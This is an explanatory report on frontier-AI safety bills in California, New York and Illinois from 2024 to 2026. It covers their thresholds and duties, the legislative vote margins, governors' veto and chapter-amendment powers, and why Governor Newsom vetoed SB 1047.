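# Lopsided Legislative Votes and Cautious Governors on Frontier AI Bills

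## What do the bills require, and what can a governor do to them?

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, by wide and sometimes nearly unanimous margins. Yet Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first of these bills, SB 1047, and a year later signed a milder successor, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Both governors were Democrats with Democratic legislatures, so ordinary party conflict does not explain their caution. In Illinois, by contrast, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits, which neither of the other two states does.

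One possible explanation for the lopsided votes, the brake hypothesis, is that legislators vote for strict AI bills because they expect the governor to stop or soften them. If it is right, a yes vote is partly what political scientists call position-taking, which means voting to be seen to hold a view, whatever the vote does to policy. Legislators can instead write a bill so that the governor will sign it, which is called anticipated reaction. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what the bills contained and what a governor can do with a passed bill.

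### Which developers the bills cover

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and all four bills start from a count of these operations, with a threshold of 10²⁶. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, defines a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold.

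A second test, in dollars, further reduces the number of companies affected. SB 1047 applied only where the computing for a training run cost more than $100 million at market prices, and RAISE as passed used the same figure. SB 53 uses revenue instead of training cost. It puts its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The final New York and Illinois laws copy that definition. Few companies meet it. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

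A threshold of this kind measures what goes into a model rather than its abilities, so a developer who gets the same ability from less computing falls outside the law. New York's legislators tried to close one such gap. The version of RAISE they passed also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version leaves out distilled models.

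### The four bills

**SB 1047 (California, 2024)**, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered developers above the 10²⁶-operation and $100 million training-cost thresholds. Before training a model, they would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

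**SB 53 (California, 2025)** requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor. Newsom signed the bill.

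**The RAISE Act (New York, 2025)**, as legislators passed it, covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It required them to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Hochul signed it on the understanding that a second bill would replace its text with language close to SB 53's.

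**SB 315 (Illinois, 2026)**, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts much the same duties on large frontier developers as SB 53 does and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. Pritzker signed it, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

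### Timeline

Most of the California dates below come from three bill trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*, and LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The dates of the Illinois votes come from Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

- **7 February 2024:** Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047. The California Senate passes it on 21 May.
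- **28–29 August 2024:** The Assembly passes SB 1047, and the Senate gives its final approval a day later.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53. The Senate passes it on 28 May.
- **12 June 2025:** Both chambers in New York pass the RAISE Act.
- **12–13 September 2025:** The Assembly passes SB 53 and the Senate accepts the changes. Newsom signs on 29 September.
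- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that a week earlier President Trump had signed an order aimed at federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect on the 1st. On the 6th, New York legislators introduce the bill that rewrites RAISE.
- **21–29 May 2026:** The Illinois Senate passes SB 315, and the General Assembly completes passage eight days later.
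- **6 July 2026:** Pritzker signs SB 315.
- **November 2026:** Newsom calls for powers over frontier AI that go beyond anything his legislature has passed.
- **December 2026:** New York's law is weeks from taking effect, on 1 January 2027. On the same day Illinois begins to require a filed disclosure statement from large developers.

### From the floor to the governor's desk

A California bill starts in one chamber, where a committee hears it, may amend it and recommends whether to pass it. The whole chamber then votes by roll call, which records how each member voted or that the member did not vote. An ordinary bill needs the votes of 21 of the 40 senators and 41 of the 80 Assembly members, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The second chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber for a concurrence vote,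 the final vote on whether to accept the changes. If the first chamber refuses, three senators and three Assembly members try to agree on a common version, according to a flow chart from the California State Senate.

Senators can therefore vote twice on substantially different versions of one bill, so a vote count means little without its date and version. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025. By the concurrence vote in September, the sponsors had accepted many amendments meant to answer opponents, including ones that removed an audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

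Justia's *California Constitution* gives the governor three choices once both chambers have passed a bill: sign it, veto it with written objections, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature. The governor usually has twelve days to act, but has until 30 September for bills that the Legislature passed just before the end of August in the second year of its session. SB 1047 was one of these bills, and Newsom vetoed it a day before the deadline. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but cannot change any other wording, so a governor who wants a different bill has to get the changes made before the final vote, or veto the bill and wait for another.

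New York's procedure gives the governor more time. The New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014), the relevant section of the state constitution, gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill while the legislature is in session, and thirty days after its final adjournment. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law during the session but dies after adjournment. The ten days begin only when the legislature delivers the bill, and the section sets no deadline for delivery. In practice, the governor's office asks for the bill when the office is ready, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes. RAISE passed in June 2025 but reached Hochul only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

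Those six months leave time for a chapter amendment, a bargain that California's rules do not provide for. The governor signs the bill as passed, and in exchange the legislature takes up a follow-up bill that changes the new law on agreed terms. Hochul wrote in her approval message for RAISE that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The follow-up bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article that RAISE had added to state law and replaces it with a new one. The original text would have taken effect ninety days after her signature, in March 2026, so Hochul was relying on legislators to pass the replacement before then. A governor's leverage in these talks comes from the threat of a veto, and MultiState reports that Hochul was said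 to have threatened one.

In both states, the legislature can override a veto with a vote of two-thirds of the members of each chamber. In California that means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, and the Legislature has 60 days to act. SB 1047 had received 48 yes votes in the Assembly, six short of the number needed for an override. The last entry in FastDemocracy's record of the bill is from the day of the veto and lists its reconsideration as pending. A legislature can't use an override to undo a chapter amendment, because it has agreed to the change.

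### Disclosure and restraint

The clauses in these bills affect developers in different ways. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information such as its safety framework, a summary of its risk assessments, or a serious incident. An independent audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, while an independent evaluation tests the model itself for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Liability clauses set what a developer owes if it breaks the law or causes harm. A restraint provision, the only one of the five that directly affects the pace of development, can stop or delay a model's training or release.

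| Bill | Disclosure | Independent audit | Required independent evaluation | Maximum civil penalties | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Safety protocol; compliance statement; incidents within 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | No | For the gravest violations, 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Conditions on training; shutdown capability; release ban; injunctions |
| SB 53, as passed | Framework; transparency reports; incidents within 15 days | No | No | $1 million | No |
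| RAISE, as passed | Safety protocol; incidents within 72 hours | No | No | $10 million, then $30 million | Deployment ban; injunctions |
| RAISE, as rewritten | Framework; transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours; filed statement | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315, as passed | Framework; transparency reports; incidents within 72 hours; filed statement | Yearly from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

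The bills share a focus on disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three enacted laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written days after the vote, called even the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed "primarily a transparency bill."

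Under the Illinois law, an auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements, but need not test any model. The Washington Examiner writes that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems", which overstates what it requires. None of the bills requires an outside test. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a company could presumably answer that it uses none.

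The two stricter bills, SB 1047 and RAISE, set similar penalties for models just over SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The developer of such a model would have faced a penalty under SB 1047 of up to $10 million for a first grave violation and $30 million for a later one. RAISE set the same amounts as flat maximums. SB 1047 would have allowed higher penalties for costlier models and also let the attorney general seek damages.

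Only SB 1047 and RAISE as passed contained restraint provisions. Under SB 1047, a developer could not start training until its protocol, cybersecurity protections and shutdown capability were in place, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. RAISE set no conditions for starting training, but it banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The ban did not depend on the developer's own judgment of the risk, so the attorney general could have disputed that judgment and asked a court for an injunction. MultiState paraphrases the ban as applying to models that the developer itself judges too risky, but the text has no such condition.

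Two features of the enacted laws fall near the line between disclosure and restraint. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence but is better classed as disclosure, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not how dangerous the model is, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. All three laws also require a developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer that promises there to withhold a model under certain conditions breaks the law if it releases the model anyway. This restrains developers to a degree, but the company decides whether to make the promise and can later amend it if it publishes its reasons.

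No chamber in any of the three states voted on a pause in AI training or a cap on its scale. Duties begin at the 10²⁶ threshold, and a developer that meets them may train a model of any size. SB 1047 came closest, because its definition of a full shutdown included halting a training run. But the bill required only the ability to do this and left developers to describe when they would.

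## How lopsided were the votes, and what do such margins usually mean?

The four bills went through ten floor votes before reaching a governor. In nine of the ten, more than two-thirds of the chamber's full membership voted yes. The exception was the California Assembly's vote on SB 1047, the only one of the four bills that a governor vetoed.

| Bill | Chamber and date | Ayes | Noes | Not voting or vacant | Ayes as share of all seats | Ayes needed to override |
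|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senate, 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 80% | 27 |
| SB 1047 | Assembly, 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 60% | 54 |
| SB 1047 | Senate concurrence, 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 75% | 27 |
| SB 53 | Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 93% | 27 |
| SB 53 | Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 | 74% | 54 |
| SB 53 | Senate concurrence, 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 | 73% | 27 |
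| RAISE | Senate, 12 June 2025 | 58 | 1 | 4 | 92% | 42 |
| RAISE | Assembly, 12 June 2025 | 119 | 22 | 9 | 79% | 100 |
| SB 315 | Senate, 21 May 2026 | 52 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 36 |
| SB 315 | House, 27 May 2026 | 110 | 0 | 8 | 93% | 71 |

The California counts come from FastDemocracy and LegiScan, and the Illinois counts from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The 58–1 vote on RAISE appears in the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025), the official transcript of that day's session. The Senate's tallies of other votes that day (New York State Senate, 2025) list four senators as excused, who, with the 59 who voted on RAISE, account for all 63 seats. In 2024, fifteen members of the California Assembly did not vote on SB 1047, and one seat was vacant.

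The share of all seats is the fairer measure because a bill in any of the three states needs a majority of the chamber's full membership, not just of those who vote, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. The two measures differ most for SB 1047 in the Assembly, where it won 75% of the votes cast but only 60% of the seats.

### Late votes and changing texts

News reports gave lower totals for two of the Assembly votes, 41–9 for SB 1047 and 45–7 for SB 53, because they quoted the first count. Assembly members can add or change their votes later the same day, as long as the result stays the same. After the first count, SB 1047 gained seven ayes and seven noes, while SB 53 gained fourteen ayes and no noes.

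On the first count, SB 1047 had exactly the 41 votes it needed. Seven more members added their ayes after their votes could no longer change the outcome, which brought the total to 48. The narrow first count doesn't mean that the bill nearly failed, since some of the seven may have been out of the room.

A similar discrepancy appears in a committee vote on SB 53 on 16 July 2025. LegiScan records the vote as 9–0 in the bill's history and 10–0 in its list of roll calls, probably because one member voted late.

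Changes to the text matter more than late votes, especially for SB 53. When the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, the bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It did not yet require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Senator Wiener added those duties in July, and three more rounds of amendments followed before the Assembly voted. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't show support for the rules that later became law. The Senate's 29–8 concurrence vote is a better measure of that support.

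The strictest version of SB 53 never came to a floor vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July version required independent audits from 2030 and applied its main duties to developers with $100 million in annual revenue. The committee approved the bill 10–0, with five of its fifteen members not voting. By the time the full Assembly voted in September, the bill no longer required audits and the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

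SB 1047 also changed between its Senate votes of 32–1 in May 2024 and 30–9 in August, and FastDemocracy lists five amended versions from that period. Opposition grew over the same months. Three Senate committees had approved the bill with no votes against it. In the Assembly, the committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 and then 11–3 in mid-August, and sixteen members voted no on the floor two weeks later. Opposition to SB 53 grew less. Its first Assembly committee approved it 12–0, its last 12–1, and the full Assembly 59–7. Both bills had less support at the end than their early votes suggested.

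### How the parties voted

Democrats held large majorities in all six chambers, so most of these bills could have passed without any Republican votes. In several cases the ayes outnumbered the Democrats, which means some Republicans voted yes. The California Senate, for example, had 30 Democrats when it passed SB 53 by 37–0, so at least seven of its ten Republicans voted for the bill.

| Vote | Democrats and Republicans in the chamber | Republicans voting yes |
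|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly | 62 and 17 | 2 |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 30 and 10 | At least 7 |
| RAISE, Senate | 41 and 22 | At least 18 |
| RAISE, Assembly | 103 and 47 | At least 16 |
| SB 315, Senate | 40 and 19 | At least 12 |
| SB 315, House | 78 and 40 | At least 32 |

Two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly. The other 46 ayes came from Democrats, so sixteen of the 62 Democrats did not vote for it. At least one of those sixteen voted no, because there were sixteen noes and only fifteen other Republicans. The remaining fifteen Democrats could all have abstained. In the Senate's concurrence vote the next day, the bill drew nine noes, and the chamber had nine Republicans. That fits a party-line vote, although the totals alone can't prove it.

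SB 53 met less Republican resistance in the Assembly. The chamber had twenty Republicans and only seven members voted no, so at least thirteen Republicans either supported the bill or did not vote. Senate support narrowed between May and September. The 29 ayes in September no longer exceeded the number of Democrats, so they could all have come from Democrats.

In New York, Jeremy Cooney was the only senator to vote against RAISE. Plural Policy, a legislative tracker, lists him as a Democrat also affiliated with the Working Families Party, so every Republican senator who voted supported the bill. Cooney gave no reason on the floor. The Assembly was more divided, but at most 22 of its 47 Republicans voted no.

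Illinois's SB 315 had the clearest support from both parties. The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran in the Senate and Tony McCombie in the House, co-sponsored it. LegiScan lists eleven Republican sponsors for SB 315 and only two sponsors, both Democrats, for SB 53.

### Could the legislatures have overridden a veto?

Every bill except SB 1047 passed with enough votes to override a veto. SB 1047 received 30 votes in the Senate, where an override needed 27, but fell six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly. Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, so they could have reached 54 without Republican help if they had won over eight of the sixteen Democrats who had withheld their support. They would have needed only six if Republicans Waldron and Mathis had voted yes again.

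RAISE passed the New York Senate with 16 more votes than an override needs, and the Assembly with 19 more. Senate Democrats could not have overridden a veto alone, because they held 41 seats and an override takes 42, but at least 18 Republicans had voted for the bill. Illinois has a lower threshold, three-fifths of each chamber, and SB 315 exceeded it by 16 votes in the Senate and 39 in the House.

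These calculations assume that everyone who votes for a bill would also vote to override the governor, which is doubtful. Voting for a popular bill carries little political risk for a legislator, but an override is a public defeat for the governor, who in all three states led the majority's party. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's Legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years. New York's legislators overrode many of Governor George Pataki's budget vetoes in 2003 and 2006, but Pataki was a Republican facing a Democratic Assembly, and overrides have been rare since. A governor who expects no override therefore has little to fear from a majority large enough to pass one.

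Vetoes themselves are much more common. Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024 and about 13% in 2025. Hochul vetoed about one in six in 2024. SB 1047 attracted far more attention than most bills, but it was one of nearly 190 that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### How unusual are such margins?

The 58–1 vote on RAISE was typical for the New York Senate that afternoon, so the margin alone does not show unusual consensus. According to the day's transcript, RAISE was one of 32 bills taken up in a single numbered run. Fourteen passed 59–0, six passed 58–1 (including RAISE), four drew between two and five no votes, and eight drew nine or more. None failed, and the median bill drew one no vote. The three bills immediately before RAISE also passed 58–1, and each allowed the Nassau County assessor to accept an application for a property-tax exemption.

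One run of bills on one day is a small and somewhat skewed sample. It came near the end of the session, when the Senate clears many local and technical bills, and it leaves out bills that senators had set aside for debate. But the Senate voted on RAISE in a similar setting. The Rules Committee sent the bill to the floor that same day, in a batch of about ninety.

For an uncontested bill, the procedure takes less than a minute. The secretary reads the title and the last section, calls the roll and announces the result. A senator who wants a debate can ask to lay the bill aside, as Senator Anthony Palumbo did earlier that day with two bills on prisons. Senator Dan Stec questioned the sponsor of another prison bill at length about staffing, contraband and appointments to an oversight commission. The only senator to speak on RAISE was its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, and he spoke after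 the secretary had called the roll.

The low number of no votes is still somewhat informative, because New York's Republicans do vote no when they object. Eighteen senators, all Republicans, opposed the governor's nominees to the parole board that day. One might have expected RAISE's ban on deploying dangerous models to draw similar opposition. City & State New York (2025) also reported intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies against AI regulation. That lobbying evidently didn't persuade senators to vote no, though it may have had an effect later.

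Other bills on AI and technology drew more opposition in the same chamber:

- **The New York AI Act (2025)**, a broader bill on transparency and discrimination in AI systems, passed the Senate 50–9 on the same day as RAISE. It then died in the Assembly, according to City & State New York.
- **The FAIR News Act (2026)**, on AI in the news, passed 53–7, in tallies from the New York State Senate (2026).
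- **The One Fair Price Act (2026)**, a priority of the state's attorney general, passed 39–21 in the Senate and 100–42 in the Assembly, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026).

RAISE was therefore less divisive than some technology bills, at least in the Senate. The margin in the Assembly was wide, but about one in six of those voting opposed the bill.

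Vote margins in California need a different reading because Democrats, who hold the majority, rarely vote no. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom whose Digital Democracy database tracks legislative votes, reported in 2024 that Democrats cast a no vote less than 1% of the time on average. A Democrat who dislikes a bill usually abstains, which hurts the bill just as much but avoids a recorded vote against a colleague. Missing votes can therefore be a better sign of Democratic doubts than no votes. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote on SB 1047 and fourteen did not vote on SB 53, though some may have been absent for unrelated reasons.

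The Illinois vote was also ordinary in some respects. Another Senate bill that month passed 58–0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Passed to Opposite Chamber* (2026). Two days before the House passed SB 315 by 110–0, it voted only 66–29 to suspend a House rule so that the bill could move faster. It had split similarly, 75–36, over suspending the same rule for the other bill. Members of both parties could evidently support a bill even after disagreeing about how quickly to handle it.

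### Why few bills lose on the floor

Floor votes are lopsided partly because legislative leaders control which bills reach the floor. A defeat wastes time and embarrasses the sponsor, so leaders have little reason to schedule a bill before they know it has the votes. Bills with too little support usually stop earlier, often without a recorded vote showing who opposed them. Floor votes are therefore mostly on bills that the majority has already agreed to pass.

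In California, much of this selection happens in the appropriations committees, which examine what a bill would cost. They put costly bills on a list called the suspense file and later go through the list in one sitting, releasing some bills and holding the others. A held bill normally goes no further that year. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 went onto the suspense file in each chamber, and the committees released them each time, which suggests that the leadership was at least willing to let the bills proceed. Legislators had therefore already made some of the most important decisions about each bill before the full chamber voted.

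The same selection effect applies to New York's AI Act, which passed the Senate 50–9 but did not get through the Assembly. Anyone who counted only the bills that passed both chambers would miss it and overestimate how readily the legislature approves AI regulation.

### How much conviction lies behind a wide margin?

A 58–1 vote is good evidence that no party or large faction had decided to oppose the bill. But near-unanimous votes are common both for bills that members care about deeply and for bills they have barely read, so the margin is weak evidence of how hard supporters would fight for the bill. The count also doesn't show whether members expected the governor to soften it, as the brake hypothesis holds.

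The floor speech on RAISE gives some idea of what senators may have thought they were supporting. Gounardes said the bill would make the largest developers write safety plans, and called it "a significant first step." He mentioned warnings from AI companies' own leaders and the danger of chemical and biological weapons, but not the deployment ban. Some senators surely read the ban in the text. But the only argument anyone made for the bill on the Senate floor was for safety plans, so the vote is better evidence of support for those than for limits on deployment.

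Legislators can also risk little by supporting a bill that the affected companies want. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Capitol News Illinois reported that the lawmakers had modelled SB 315 on the laws in New York and California. A yes vote mostly extended rules that large developers already faced elsewhere, and the main addition was the yearly audit. This makes the 110–0 vote less surprising, though it does not explain why nobody objected to the audits.

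The list of co-sponsors in Illinois suggests that many legislators wanted public credit for the bill. Of the 32 senators on it, 23 added their names after the Senate had passed the bill, including seven of the eight Republicans. Seventeen of the 23 joined only after the House had passed it too. Their signatures could no longer affect whether the bill passed, so they look like position-taking. The senators may still have been sincere, since a politician who believes in a bill also has reason to be seen supporting it. They evidently thought AI safety was a good cause to be associated with.

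The Assembly vote on SB 1047 was the least lopsided, and it probably reveals the most about conviction. The bill was the strictest of the four, it reached the floor after months of growing opposition, and on the first count it had no votes to spare. Forty-six Democrats supported it even though abstaining would have been easy and normal. Sixteen other Democrats did not, at a time when their party had enough members for a two-thirds majority by itself. The Assembly's support for a strict bill was real but well short of the consensus that the Senate's 32–1 vote had suggested three months earlier.

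## Why did Governor Newsom veto SB 1047?

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, applied regardless of how companies would use them, and lacked a basis in evidence. The bill's text partly supports each objection, but the objections probably don't explain the whole decision. In the weeks before the veto, Newsom had talked more about protecting California's lead in AI, and technology companies, investors and members of Congress had pressed him to reject the bill.

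### What the bill required

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom would have required each developer to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. This protocol was the centre of the bill. It had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance, and a yearly audit would have covered all of the developer's safety duties.

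The shutdown requirement did not cover copies of the model that other people had downloaded. This matters for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can run or modify the model. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut those customers off.

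Employees and contractors of these developers could report safety violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the bill banned retaliation against them. They could also report any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small for the bill's other rules. The attorney general could seek an injunction before a violation caused harm, but the largest penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

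### What legislators removed in August

Senator Wiener had already softened the bill on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes. His amendments removed perjury charges for false safety certifications, most penalties for violations that had caused no harm, and a planned state agency to oversee developers, the Frontier Model Division.

The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took account of concerns from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) had argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to enforce detailed standards in advance. It wanted the law to hold companies responsible if poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic got most of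 its larger requests and several of its smaller ones.

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in the bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though an existing agency and a nine-member board took over some of its work |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly granted, though the attorney general could still seek injunctions |
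| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Granted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Granted |
| Count the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
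| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

Startups and open-source developers also won changes, which Nathan Calvin listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's outside sponsors. For example, a company that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have no duties under the bill. Developers would no longer have to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care". Reasonable care, the standard courts already use in most injury cases, means taking the precautions a reasonable person would take.

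Some news reports overstated the cuts to the bill. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that Wiener had removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but the attorney general could still seek an injunction. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach", though it still thought, without being certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

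The amendments won over few opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they seemed "more about optics than substance." In a 19 August letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, members of Congress acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### Newsom's reasons, tested against the text

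In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but accepted much of the case for regulation. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. His openness to a state law put him at odds with OpenAI and several members of Congress, who had opposed the bill partly because they wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

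Newsom first objected to the bill's size threshold. He argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was right that the threshold left a gap. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the amount of computing that brought a model under the law, but only new legislation could have lowered the $100 million cost floor. If computing had become cheaper, a future model as capable as those the bill covered could have fallen below that floor.

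Supporters had a good reason to want the threshold, since it would spare startups the cost of compliance. A law that misses some dangerous models can still make the others safer, so the gap in coverage seems a better argument for a second law than for a veto. Newsom's best reply is that an incomplete law can reduce the pressure to pass a better one. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported SB 1047, argued on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered more models. That seems right, given how many companies a lower threshold would have affected.

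Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill's duties did apply to a covered model whatever its use, so a developer that offered one only for customer service would still have needed a safety protocol and a yearly audit. But the bill set no standards for customer service itself. It would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and a basic function rarely would.

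People disagree about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The same model may pose more danger when it runs a power grid than when it drafts emails, and rules on uses can also reach the small models that SB 1047 missed. However, the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use of it, and can't recall the weights after publishing them. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will ignore a rule against that use. Rules on uses could also burden many more businesses, a warning Mowshowitz quotes from Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

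Newsom's remaining objection was that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and keep pace with the technology. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing. But SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such guidance, and the state's own guidance and auditing rules to be consistent with it. It would also have required the state to update the computing threshold every year in light of the scientific literature.

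These provisions address the complaint about keeping pace better than the complaint about evidence. The catastrophes the bill addressed had not happened, and Anthropic had written in July that most existing systems could not yet cause them. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, but the evidence was mostly about how AI was likely to develop. It is hard to say how much of that evidence a legislature should demand before acting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that early measures might prove unnecessary but waiting might make mitigation impossible.

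Newsom's demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with his statement that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence he wanted, because it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

### Who asked for a veto, and who for a signature

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) argued that AI raised national security questions that belonged with the federal government, and warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He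 had a point, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain. It is therefore hard to see what amendment would have satisfied the company.

Meta's main concern was open models. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a safety protocol still had to address what other people might do by modifying the model, which is much harder for a company that publishes its weights.

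Investors and business groups made broader economic arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, calling its requirements premature. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies also asked for a veto, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". The August amendments had already weakened both objections by holding developers to a standard of reasonable care for most of their safety duties.

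Eight California Democrats in the US House wrote to Newsom on 15 August, urging him to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also contacted state legislators before a key vote, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and an ally of Newsom, also opposed the bill. Her motives may have been mixed, because Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress and her daughter was likely to compete with him for the seat.

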